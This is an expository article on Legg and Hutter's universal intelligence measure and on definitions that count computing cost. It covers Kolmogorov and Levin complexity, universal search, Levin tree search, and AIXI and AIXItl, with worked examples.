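# Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and definitions that count computing cost

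## Agents, environments, program length and computing cost

Universal intelligence (Υ, the Greek capital upsilon) is a mathematical measure of how well a machine achieves goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter score each machine by its expected reward across all environments that a program can simulate, giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. The amount of computation a machine uses does not affect its score. Other researchers have proposed definitions that penalize computation, and these can rank the same machines differently.

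Suppose two machines would respond identically to everything that could happen to them, but one computes a billion times more than the other before each response. Much of the disagreement is about whether these machines are equally intelligent.

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behavior alone does not determine whether something is intelligent. He imagines a list of every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. The list is extremely long but finite. A machine finds the entries that begin with the conversation so far, picks one and types the next sentence from that entry. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the programmers who wrote the list.

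Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care whether the agent is efficient", so long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments. Their answer to the question about the two machines is therefore yes. They also point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain is smaller.

Block's machine is a slightly awkward test of that answer, though. In a second version, Block stores the conversations as a tree, so the machine only has to follow one branch per sentence, which takes very little time. It still needs an enormous memory and an enormous amount of earlier work by its programmers. Block objects to the kind of processing the machine does, regardless of the amount, so one can agree with him and still have no view on whether slow thinking is less intelligent than fast thinking.

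### A game with two coins

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions based on a history of observations and rewards. An *environment* is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and rewards. A reward is a number that measures how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

Legg and Hutter use a game to illustrate how an agent interacts with its environment. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player keeps both coins if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the guess is its action. The environment is the system that tosses the coins and pays out. The observation is how the coins land, and the reward is either a dollar or zero.

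Two fair coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. A player who always guesses 1 therefore has an expected reward of 50 cents a round. Always guessing 0 or always guessing 2 brings that down to 25 cents, and picking among the three guesses at random gives about 33 cents.

In the formal version the agent is a function π. It takes the whole history so far (observation, reward, action, observation, reward and so on) and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment μ is a similar function, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward. Put the two together and they determine an expected total reward:

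V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here rᵢ is the reward in round i and E is the average over everything that could happen. A game that pays a dollar every round forever would make this sum infinite, so Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game would qualify if it paid half a dollar for a correct guess in the first round, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on. Always guessing 1 would then have a value of 0.5.

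The function π contains no information about how the agent arrives at its action. An agent that guesses 1 immediately and an agent that simulates a billion pairs of tosses before each round and then guesses 1 are the same function, so they have the same value in every environment. In the game as Legg and Hutter first describe it, the second agent would guess too late, because the coins would already have settled. The formal version has no such deadline. The agent and environment take turns, and the next round starts whenever the agent has acted. The environment also cannot deduct reward for slow thinking, because it receives only the agent's action.

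### Program length and the reference machine

A measure that gives simple environments more weight needs a definition of "simple". The one that Legg and Hutter use is program length. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory, and a universal one can run any program that any other Turing machine can run, if it also gets a suitable interpreter. Pick one universal machine in advance, call it the *reference machine* U, and write programs for it as strings of bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x is then the length of the shortest program that produces it:

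K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times in a loop. A long string of random coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than those strings. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

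Legg and Hutter define the complexity of an environment in much the same way. An environment's program must calculate the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history. It does not have to predict the random outcomes, so a game of chance can count as computable. Legg and Hutter put all such environments in a numbered list, and the complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that outputs its number.

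No general method can compute K. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those keep running with no sign of whether they will ever stop.

The choice of reference machine matters less than one might fear, at least for complicated objects. Suppose someone replaces U with another universal machine U′. There is some program q that makes U′ behave like U, so any program for U also works on U′ with q in front of it:

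K on U′ ≤ K on U + length(q)

The extra term, the interpreter's length, is the same for every object. The argument also works in the other direction with a different interpreter, so the two complexities never differ by more than a constant. An interpreter of 1,000 bits is negligible for an object of a billion bits, but it is far longer than the shortest program of a 20-bit environment. Environments with such short programs get the most weight.

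Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. The issue is still open. In *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, write that the choice of machine may matter in practice as well as in theory.

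### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long the shortest program takes to run. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives chess endgames as an example. A short program can contain the rules of chess and a definition of best play, which together determine whether each position with only a few pieces left is won, drawn or lost. The complete table of results therefore has low complexity, but producing it takes an enormous amount of computation. A random string has high complexity but takes little computation to produce, because its shortest program is about as long as the string and only has to print it.

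Two short programs with the same output can also differ greatly in running time. Sunehag considers a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbor, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. The task is to find the value of one cell after T steps. The obvious program updates the row step by step, which takes T(T + 1)/2 cell updates, or 524,800 for T = 1,024.

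After two steps the middle cell has entered the sum twice and cancels out, so a cell's new value is its original value plus the original value of the cell two places to the right. The same argument applies to four steps, eight steps and every further power of two. For T = 1,024, a program can therefore take a shortcut and add the cell's original value to that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. A machine that has to move along the row to reach that cell takes time proportional to T, while the obvious program takes time proportional to T². Neither program gets noticeably longer as T grows, so program length alone barely separates them. Some measures do separate them, such as Levin complexity, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program length.

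### Three costs that are easy to confuse

Legg and Hutter suggest counting an environment's running time in practical tests based on their definition, partly because a very short program that runs for an enormous time does not seem especially simple. This would change how much each environment counts towards the agent's score, but it would not penalize the agent for its own computation, however long that took.

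Either the agent or the environment can need far more computation than the other. If an environment updates Sunehag's row of cells step by step and rewards correct predictions, an agent that uses the shortcut does far less work than the environment. Another of Sunehag's examples can show the opposite. A program accepts exactly one string of n bits, and a searcher tries the strings one after another. With n = 30, there are about 1.07 billion strings to try. An environment that runs the program once, on the agent's answer, does almost no work compared with an agent that searches this way. Each bit of the answer given in advance halves the search, so ten bits reduce it to about a million tries.

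The same example shows how computing cost differs from the experience an agent needs. An agent with its own copy of the checking program can test a billion strings internally and give the right answer in the first round. An agent without a copy can test a string only by submitting it, so its search may take a billion rounds. If the available reward shrinks each round, the second agent gets almost nothing, while the first gets the full amount.

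I think this is where Legg and Hutter's position is most open to attack.

Legg and Hutter write in the same paper that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually solve a problem without much intelligence. Their score is consistent with this when the agent tries the solutions in the environment, because each failed trial uses up a round. However, failed trials that the agent runs internally do not lower its score.

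Experience, by contrast, does affect the score. Legg and Hutter call an agent that learns quickly "data efficient", and such an agent collects more reward because it spends fewer rounds acting poorly. Suppose the two coins each land heads 80% of the time, and the game pays a full dollar every round. A guess of 2 is right 64% of the time and a guess of 1 only 32%. An agent that starts out guessing 1 earns less than one that guesses 2 from the start. On average, the difference is $3.20 if it needs 10 rounds to notice the bias and $32 if it needs 100.

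Spending more rounds on learning can still increase an agent's total reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to get a reward of 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds, the first has about 90 and the second 36. Their totals are equal at round 640, and the second is ahead after that. Which agent is better depends on how much early rewards count relative to later ones.

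An agent can need very little experience but a great deal of computation. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ, is the extreme case. Genewein and colleagues describe its method of prediction as the most data efficient, on average over all computable environments, but no computer can run it. They use a separate term, algorithmic efficiency, for the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance.

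A measure of computing cost must also specify when counting starts. Sunehag notes that building a chess endgame table is a different task from consulting it during play, and that a neural network trained on the results of a chess engine's search can play strongly without searching. Such a network needs little computation during play because the search was done earlier. Computing cost in the narrow sense covers only the time, memory or energy that the agent uses to choose its actions, so it excludes that earlier search.

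Some researchers think that claims about an agent's abilities make little sense if they leave out computing cost. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) defines an agent's generality as its expected performance over a range of tasks within a given resource budget. Since performance usually changes with the budget, the paper treats "this agent is general" as incomplete without a stated budget.

### An example with three agents

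The following numbers are invented. They describe a world with only three environments, E1 to E3, and three agents called Reflex, Learner and Searcher.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | Agent's computing cost (steps) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Environment's K (bits) | 2 | 3 | 5 | – |
| Environment's running time (steps) | 4 | 1,024 | 8 | – |
| Reflex's expected reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Learner's expected reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1,000 |
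| Searcher's expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

There are infinitely many real environments, and their programs are much longer than those in the example. The example also assumes that each environment has only one program worth considering and that an agent's computing cost is the same in every environment. The table has no column for experience because an agent that learns slowly already has a lower expected reward.

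E2 has a shorter program than E3, so it is simpler by that measure, but it takes 128 times as long to run. The agent Searcher takes a million times as many steps as Learner, which takes a hundred times as many as Reflex.

Searcher also gets more reward than Learner in all three environments, and Learner gets more than Reflex. So if the score is a weighted sum of rewards with positive weights, changing the weights cannot change the order of the agents. A definition that ranks Learner or Reflex first has to use the last column.

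## Levin's complexity measure and universal search, 1973 to 1984

A definition that counts computing time needs a rule for weighing time against whatever else it measures. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin, then a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, arrived at a simple one: adding one bit to a program's length counts the same as doubling its running time. Levin was studying how fast a machine can find something that is hard to find but easy to recognize, and was not trying to define intelligence.

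In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Levin (1973) defines a search problem as finding, for a given x, some y of comparable length that stands in a certain relation to x. A program must be able to check the relation in time comparable to the length of x. "Comparable" here means up to a fixed power, such as the square or cube of the length. Factoring is an example. Finding the factors of a large number may take extremely long, but multiplying them to check the answer is quick.

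Most of the two-page note is about six problems that are at least as hard as every other search problem, a property now called NP-completeness. Near the end, Levin states a second theorem in one sentence: every search problem has an algorithm that solves it in the best possible time, up to a constant factor and an added term comparable to the length of x. The note does not describe the algorithm.

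In *Hardness of Search Problems*, an undated account of this work, Levin explains why his paper combined the algorithm with the hard problems. Kolmogorov thought the algorithm was too abstract and straightforward to publish, and was more interested in the hard problems. He agreed to support a paper on the algorithm if Levin also included those problems. The problems then got most of the attention. Trakhtenbrot (1984), a mathematician who followed the work from Novosibirsk, writes that people there never learned how Levin's algorithm worked, which is why Sazonov published a separate algorithm in 1980.

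### Adding the logarithm of time

The algorithm depends on a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that includes running time. The *Levin complexity* of an object x is

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log₂ t : U(p) produces x within t steps }

where U is the reference machine and the minimum is over all programs p and times t. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the same definition with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. Levin's *Randomness Conservation Inequalities* (1984) has natural logarithms throughout, which only changes the unit.

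Suppose a program of 100 bits produces x in 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and another program of 120 bits produces it in 1,024 steps. If we consider only these two programs, K(x) is 100, because K ignores time. The first program's total under Kt is 100 + 40 = 140 and the second's is 120 + 10 = 130, so Kt(x) is 130. The second program is 20 bits longer, so it has the lower total if it is more than about a million times faster, and it is about a billion times faster.

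Sunehag's two programs for the row of cells also differ in how many bits their running time adds. For T = 1,024, the obvious program makes 524,800 updates, which adds 19 bits, while the shortcut adds about 10. The shortcut has the lower total as long as its program is less than 9 bits longer than the obvious one. Each doubling of T gives it roughly one more bit of advantage.

In the three-agent example, the environments E1, E2 and E3 have K values of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Adding the logarithm of each one's running time gives Kt values of 4, 13 and 8, so E2 goes from second simplest to most complex. Levin complexity does not rank the agents, because it has no term for reward.

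The logarithm penalizes running time only mildly. A program that runs a trillion times slower than another scores about the same if it is 40 bits shorter. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* that measures of this kind therefore permit exponentially long computations.

### Why Kt is computable

K is uncomputable because a program that is still running might yet produce x, however long we have waited. Kt is computable because it also counts running time, so we can rule out a program once it has run for too long. A program that contains x and prints it gives an upper bound. If x has 1,000 bits, and the printing program has 1,050 bits and takes 1,024 steps, its total is 1,050 + log₂ 1,024 = 1,060, so Kt(x) is at most 1,060. A program of 1,000 bits can beat that only if it finishes in fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps, and a program of 500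 bits only if it finishes in fewer than 2⁵⁶⁰. Programs longer than 1,060 bits cannot beat it. We can therefore compute Kt(x) by running a finite number of programs, each up to a known cutoff, and taking the lowest total among those that produce x, or 1,060 if none beats it.

The procedure always ends, but for a string like this one it would take up to about 2¹⁰⁶⁰ steps. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira state that exponential time is enough to decide whether Kt(x) is below a given number. A fast method seems very unlikely to exist, but as of October 2026 no one had proved that there is none.

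Levin also justifies using the logarithm of the running time rather than the running time itself. A single algorithm can list all objects whose Kt equals n bits in time proportional to 2ⁿ, and Kt is, up to a constant, the smallest measure for which this is possible. So finding x without knowing anything about it in advance takes time of roughly 2 to the power Kt(x).

### Universal search, phase by phase

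*Universal search* uses that list to solve problems. It runs all programs side by side, checks each output, and stops when one passes. A program of l bits gets a 2^(−l) share of the total time.

These shares must not add up to more than 1. There are 2ˡ strings of l bits, so if all of them were programs, the programs of any one length would use up all the time. The usual solution is a code in which no program is the beginning of another, such as 0, 10, 110 and so on. A machine that reads coin tosses as its program then has a probability of 2^(−l) of reading any particular program of l bits. It can read only one program this way, so the probabilities, and therefore the shares, sum to at most 1.

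A real computer cannot start infinitely many programs at once, so the search proceeds in phases. In phase k, it runs each program of length l ≤ k bits from the beginning for 2^(k−l) steps, and the whole phase takes at most 2^k steps.

| Phase | Steps in the phase (at most) | Steps for a 1-bit program | Steps for a 2-bit program | Steps for a 3-bit program |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
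| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |

Suppose that only the 3-bit program produces a correct answer, and that it needs 5 steps including the check. The search interrupts it after one step in phase 3, two steps in phase 4 and four steps in phase 5. In phase 6 the program gets eight steps and finishes. By then the search has used at most 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 126 steps.

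The general bound follows in the same way. Let p be a program of l bits that produces a correct answer in t steps, again with the check included. If the programs really did run in parallel, p would need t steps at a share of 2^(−l), so it would finish after 2ˡ × t steps in total. In the phased version, p finishes in the first phase k for which 2^(k−l) is at least t. The phase before was too short, so 2ᵏ is less than 2 × 2ˡ × t. All the earlier phases together take less time than the last one, which at most doubles the total again:

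total time < 4 × 2ˡ × t

For the 3-bit program, this gives a limit of 160 steps, instead of the 40 it would be if the programs really ran in parallel. Restarting and overshooting cause this factor of 4, which matters little compared with 2ˡ.

The search is linked to Kt because 2ˡ × t equals 2 to the power (l + log₂ t), so phase k finds exactly those outputs for which program length plus the logarithm of time is at most k. Trakhtenbrot describes Levin's original idea as going through all candidate answers in order of increasing Kt, instead of in a fixed order, such as by length, as traditional exhaustive search does. The programs may also read the problem x, so the order changes from one problem to the next.

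### What the constant factor means

The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the best one determines how long the search takes. For a small problem, this may be the program that prints the answer, and universal search is then no better than trying all answers. For a large problem, it is more likely to be a program that works the answer out. If some program of 100 bits can solve every instance of size n in n² steps, universal search needs at most about 4 × 2¹⁰⁰ × n² steps. The factor 2¹⁰⁰ does not grow with n, which is why Levin could call the algorithm optimal up to a constant.

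In practice the constant is enormous. Suppose each program needs only one step and the machine runs 10¹⁸ steps a second. With true parallel running, universal search reaches a 20-bit program after about a million steps, which takes a trillionth of a second. A 60-bit program takes a little over a second, and an 80-bit program takes about two weeks. A 100-bit program, about as long as twelve typed characters, takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), or 40,000 years.

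How well universal search rates as a problem solver therefore depends heavily on the definition. Nothing beats it on problems whose solutions can be checked quickly if the definition compares only how running time grows with problem size. But if every solver gets one year on the same machine, universal search will not run even one step of any program longer than 84 bits in that time. A solver written for the specific problem would win easily, provided its method takes more than about ten characters to write down.

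Part of this may be avoidable in principle. Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that three of Levin's fundamental results involve running times exponential in the length of certain programs, and studies whether the dependence could be polynomial instead.

Universal search is easy to write down, but its speed on hard problems is unknown. If a fast program for NP-complete problems exists, universal search is already fast on them, up to a constant factor, even if no one ever identifies that program. Whether such a program exists is the question of whether P equals NP.

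### When the bound applies

The most important condition is the quick check. Universal search produces a huge number of wrong answers on the way to a right one, and it has to reject them all. The running time t in the bound includes the check, so if checking an answer takes a year, the bound is at least 2ˡ years. The method suits factoring, finding proofs and finding short, fast programs that generate a given string. It does not directly apply to an agent in an unfamiliar environment, which often cannot tell whether a plan is good except by acting on it. (Hutter later removed the need for a quick check by having the search look for proofs that a program is correct.)

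Trakhtenbrot stresses that Levin's theorem covers only cases where a solution y exists. If none exists, the search as described goes on forever. He mentions an open question, promoted by the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis, of whether there is an algorithm that is optimal both when a solution exists and when it does not.

The constant depends on the type of machine. Switching between many programs takes time, and on some machines this overhead grows as the search goes on. Levin proves the theorem for Kolmogorov-Uspensky algorithms, a model of computation in which a machine can rearrange its memory as it works.

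### Solomonoff's use of the method

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of program length, saw universal search as a basis for artificial intelligence. His *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1985) replaces the share 2^(−l) with a probability that reflects the information the machine already has.

The argument starts with a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, but bet i costs dᵢ dollars and has a probability pᵢ of winning. A gambler who wants to spend as little as possible before the first win should always take the remaining bet with the highest pᵢ/dᵢ. The same rule applies to candidate solutions, with the time tᵢ needed to generate and test each one in place of dollars, so they should be tested in order of increasing tᵢ/pᵢ. The machine does not know these times in advance, so it sets a time limit, tries every candidate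 for which t/p is below the limit, and doubles the limit if none works.

Solomonoff puts the total at less than 2t/p, where t and p are the values for the correct solution. (The worst case seems to be 4t/p, as in the phased search above, because the last limit can be almost twice what was needed.) Solomonoff argues that if the probabilities contain all the available information about the problem, no method can be more than twice as fast. If the machine can also revise the probabilities during the search, the factor is 4.

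Solomonoff warns against reading this as a solution to most of artificial intelligence. The huge constant is still there in the form of 1/p, which is small only if someone has already put the relevant knowledge into the probabilities.

One of Solomonoff's examples shows how experience can do this. A machine is given the expression "35, 41, +" followed by 76 and has to work out the rule. It can build programs from seven symbols, three for the parts of the input and four for the arithmetic operations. The right program is "first number, second number, add". If all seven symbols are equally likely, this program has a probability of 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/343. Writing down 76 as a 16-bit number has a probability of 1/65,536, so the program is about 190 times more probable. After many such examples, the machine learns that the program always begins with the first number and then the second, which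 raises the program's probability to about 1/7. Once it also learns that the operation depends on the sign in the input, the probability is close to 1.

Solomonoff planned to repeat this for every problem. After solving one, the machine would spend about as long again compressing the solution together with everything it had learned before, and the shorter codes would make useful steps more probable next time. The paper also covers problems with a deadline, such as designing, within six months, the cheapest car that meets certain specifications. In these problems the limit on computing time is part of the problem, and the machine has to find the best answer it can within that limit.

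Solomonoff reports that "very little has been programmed", and the only program written specifically for the system compressed text.

### Learned policies in place of program length

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) measures the value of learning in the same units. It shows that if past data shorten the description of the path to a solution by Δ bits, universal search finds the solution 2^Δ times faster. In the example with 10¹⁸ steps a second, learning that takes 30 bits off a 100-bit program would cut the search from 40,000 years to about 20 minutes.

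Levin tree search is a practical method built on this idea. Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, adapted universal search to puzzles in which an agent must find a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. The possible sequences form a tree, and a *policy*, usually a neural network, gives each action a probability. The probability π(n) of a position n is the product of the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. If d(n) is the number of those actions, the search always continues from the unexplored position with the lowest

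(d(n) + 1) / π(n)

Here 1/π(n) replaces 2ˡ, and depth replaces running time. The depth is necessary because a search guided by probability alone can follow one branch forever. If every position on an infinite branch has probability 1/2, the search never reaches a solution with probability 1/4.

The search expands at most (d(n*) + 1)/π(n*) positions before it reaches a solution n*. If c is this bound, then every position n that the search has expanded when it gets to n* satisfies (d(n) + 1)/π(n) ≤ c. Each branch of the tree therefore contains at most c × π positions, where π is the probability of the branch's endpoint. The probabilities of all the endpoints sum to at most 1, so the tree has at most c positions.

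In a puzzle with two actions at each step and a solution 20 steps away, a policy that has learned nothing gives the solution a probability of 1/2²⁰, and the search examines at most 22 million positions. If the policy gives the right action a probability of 0.9 every time, the limit is 173. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) contains a matching lower bound, which shows that with an untrained policy the search must go through nearly all of a tree like this one. The same paper trains the policy to shorten the search by minimizing the upper bound directly.

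Later versions add other kinds of guidance. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) includes an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) takes the probabilities from a language model. Each action is a step in a written chain of reasoning, and the purpose is to find a solution with a limited number of calls to the model.

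The newest variant, root-LTS, in effect starts a separate Levin tree search at every position it has expanded and divides the effort among these searches by weight. This can break a long problem into shorter ones. In the 20-step puzzle with the ignorant policy, the guaranteed limit falls from 22 million to about 20,000 if the starting position and the one halfway to the solution each hold at least a tenth of the total weight.

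Someone still has to choose the weights. In *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026) derive them by combining a grouping of the positions into regions with a learned estimate of the distance to the goal. They compared this hybrid with several other methods on new problems in four games. One was weighted A*, a classic search algorithm guided only by estimated distance. Another, from *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (2025), uses a neural network to generate intermediate goals. The table gives the average number of positions expanded and the average time.

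| Game | Levin tree search | Weighted A* | Subgoal method | Hybrid root-LTS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BoulderDash | 195,451 (119.86 s) | 481 (0.73 s) | 360 (2.70 s) | 93 (0.58 s) |
| CraftWorld | 306,224 (373.44 s) | 1,888 (3.62 s) | 1,413 (8.67 s) | 1,348 (4.59 s) |
| Sokoban | 1,914 (0.76 s) | 1,201 (0.51 s) | 1,631 (1.56 s) | 1,736 (1.10 s) |
| Traveling salesman | 217 (0.33 s) | 180,381 (62.75 s) | 46 (0.49 s) | 56 (0.38 s) |

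The hybrid does far better than plain Levin tree search in CraftWorld and in BoulderDash, where the plain version solved only 10 of 100 test problems. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the gain is small and weighted A* is better than both. Tuero and colleagues attribute much of the worst performance to unfinished training, which left some methods with a largely uninformed policy or distance estimate.

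The guarantees cover only the number of positions a search expands, which is also a somewhat misleading measure of the computation it needs. In the traveling salesman game, the subgoal method expands about a fifth as many positions as plain Levin tree search but takes longer, because generating the subgoals requires a lot of computation.

They also do not include training. Training the hybrid on BoulderDash levels with 10% dirt tiles, which are irrelevant to the task but multiply the number of possible positions, took 19 million expanded positions and 5.4 hours of computing time. With 50% dirt, it took 97 million positions and 30 hours.

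## AIXI and Hutter's time-bounded algorithms, 2000 to 2004

Universal search needs a quick way to check answers, which an agent rarely has. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, points out that an agent might need its whole life to find out how well one program behaves, and could then test no others. Marcus Hutter instead began by defining AIXI, the best possible agent with no limit on computation, and then looked for a version that a computer could run. He introduced both in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) and explained them in more detail in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003).

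### The AIXI equation

Suppose AIXI will act for m rounds. In round k it chooses the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(xₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(xₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(xₘ) [(rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ)]

where

ξ(x₁…xₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length(q)), over all programs q that answer a₁…aₘ with x₁…xₘ

Here, a is an action, x is the observation and reward that follow it, and r is the reward alone. The parentheses after each max or Σ show what it ranges over. Everything before round k has already happened, so only the actions and observations from round k onward vary.

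The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The term ξ (xi, which gives AIXI its name) is a sum over all programs on the reference machine, each treated as a possible environment. The sum excludes any program that would not have produced the observations and rewards AIXI has received so far. Each remaining program has a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves its weight. An environment whose shortest program has K bits therefore gets a weight of at least 2^(−K).

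These programs contain no randomness, but together they can represent a game of chance. A program that includes a list of ten coin tosses is about ten bits longer than one that contains only the rules of the game. The programs for the 1,024 possible lists all have about the same weight, so the mixture gives heads and tails about equal probability on each toss.

The rest of the equation describes how AIXI plans. For every way the first m − 1 rounds could go, AIXI finds which last action has the highest expected reward. It then averages over what the environment might do in the round before, picks the best action for that round, and repeats this for each earlier round back to the present.

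Suppose AIXI must choose between two buttons, and only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. In both programs, button A gives a reward of 0.5 every round. Button B gives nothing in the first program and 1 every round in the second. The programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the first is four times as probable as the second. With one round left, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so AIXI presses A. With ten rounds left, always pressing A gives a total of 5. Pressing B first gives a 20% chance of a total of 10 and an 80% chance of getting nothing that round, then 4.5 from pressing A in the other nine. The average is 5.6, so AIXI presses B.

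AIXI therefore has no separate rule for exploring. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it explores when it expects the information to increase later reward, and stops when it is certain enough.

The AIXI equation does not depend on computing time. In an example from Hutter, AIXI receives a public key and an encrypted message. It needs very little experience to learn how to decrypt the message, because the public key determines the secret factors and a short program can find them. That program would take impractically long to run, but only the length of its code matters in the equation. Hutter calls this separation of data efficiency from computing time one of the key insights of the theory.

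Hutter ranks one agent at least as high as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI comes first in this order, from which Legg and Hutter later derived Υ. AIXI can still do badly in some environments, because one wrong action in the first round might cut off all reward for good, and an agent that does not know the environment cannot always avoid such an action. Hutter shows that no universal agent can, in every environment, approach the long-run average reward of an agent that knows the environment in advance.

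### Why AIXI is incomputable

Calculating ξ exactly requires determining which programs reproduce a given history but, as with K, any program that is still running might yet do so. A machine can only approximate ξ from below, adding a program's weight once its output matches the history. Hutter concluded in 2003 that a computer could still approximate AIXI's action, and that its answer would eventually be right, although nobody would know when.

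In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that AIXI with an unlimited future, as Hutter originally defined it, is not even limit computable. A function is limit computable if a program can keep revising its answer so that it approaches the correct one. This version of AIXI fails that test for two reasons.

One reason AIXI is not limit computable is that actions can tie. If two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates can keep overtaking each other, and the choice may never settle. Either action would do, but a tie is hard to detect. The other reason is that the original formula for the value of an infinite future assumes the interaction never breaks off. Leike and Hutter use a different formula and accept any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable, but there is still no way to know how close its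 current answer is.

### Planning with known probabilities

Even if K were known for every environment, and with it the probabilities AIXI needs, AIXI would still have to plan. A direct calculation goes through every possible sequence of actions and responses. The coin game has three guesses and three results, so each round has nine combinations. Ten rounds give 3.5 billion sequences, and thirty give 4.2 × 10²⁸. A machine that handles 10¹⁸ sequences a second would need about 1,300 years for the thirty rounds.

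In the coin game, the player needs to look only one round ahead because a guess does not affect later tosses. Hutter notes that in chess, which has no such shortcut, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly. For an agent with a camera and a screen, he assumes about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ combinations of action and perception, which makes looking even one round ahead infeasible.

Better planning methods help in particular cases, but probably not in general. Leike and Hutter cite a result that, when the planner knows the environment but can observe it only in part, deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected reward is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

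Hutter first considered limiting the environments to programs of at most l bits that run within t steps. Each round would then take about 2^l times as much computation as brute-force planning in one such environment. He rejected this because it would only guarantee that the agent beats brute-force planners. An agent that chose its actions more cleverly could still be better and much faster.

### AIXItl

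AIXItl therefore searches through programs for agents rather than programs for environments. In each round, every program outputs an action and a number w, an estimate of the reward the program will collect from then on. AIXItl performs the action with the highest w.

A program could win by always outputting a huge w. AIXItl therefore admits a program only if there is a proof that w never exceeds the program's true expected reward under ξ, whatever the history. A program can meet this requirement and still output a useful w, because expected reward under ξ can be approximated from below. With enough time, the proved estimates can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's own expected reward.

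Before the first round, AIXItl goes through all strings of L bits, keeps those that are valid proofs of this kind, and discards any program longer than l bits. In each round it runs all the remaining programs for up to t steps each. If a program does not finish in time, its w is 0. Each program keeps the information it stored in earlier rounds, and a different program can have the highest w in each round.

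Suppose three programs estimate their expected rewards as 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and only the first two have proofs. AIXItl ignores the third program and follows the second. It would still follow the second even if the first program's true expected reward were 0.8, because it compares only the proved estimates.

Hutter's theorem has the same limitation. It states that AIXItl is "effectively" at least as intelligent as any program within the limits that has a proof of at most L bits. Here "effectively" means the comparison uses the estimates w, not the actual rewards. A program that acts well therefore still ranks low if it cannot justify a high estimate.

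Each round takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. The table uses t = 1,000,000 steps and a machine that runs 10¹⁸ steps a second.

| Maximum program length l (bits) | Steps per round | Time per round |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10¹² | 1 microsecond |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 40 billion years |

The preparation usually takes longer, because checking the proofs takes time of order L² × 2^L and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program itself. With L = 200, this is about 6 × 10⁶⁴ steps, which would take 2 × 10³⁹ years on the same machine. Hutter writes that a direct implementation is possible "at best" for toy environments.

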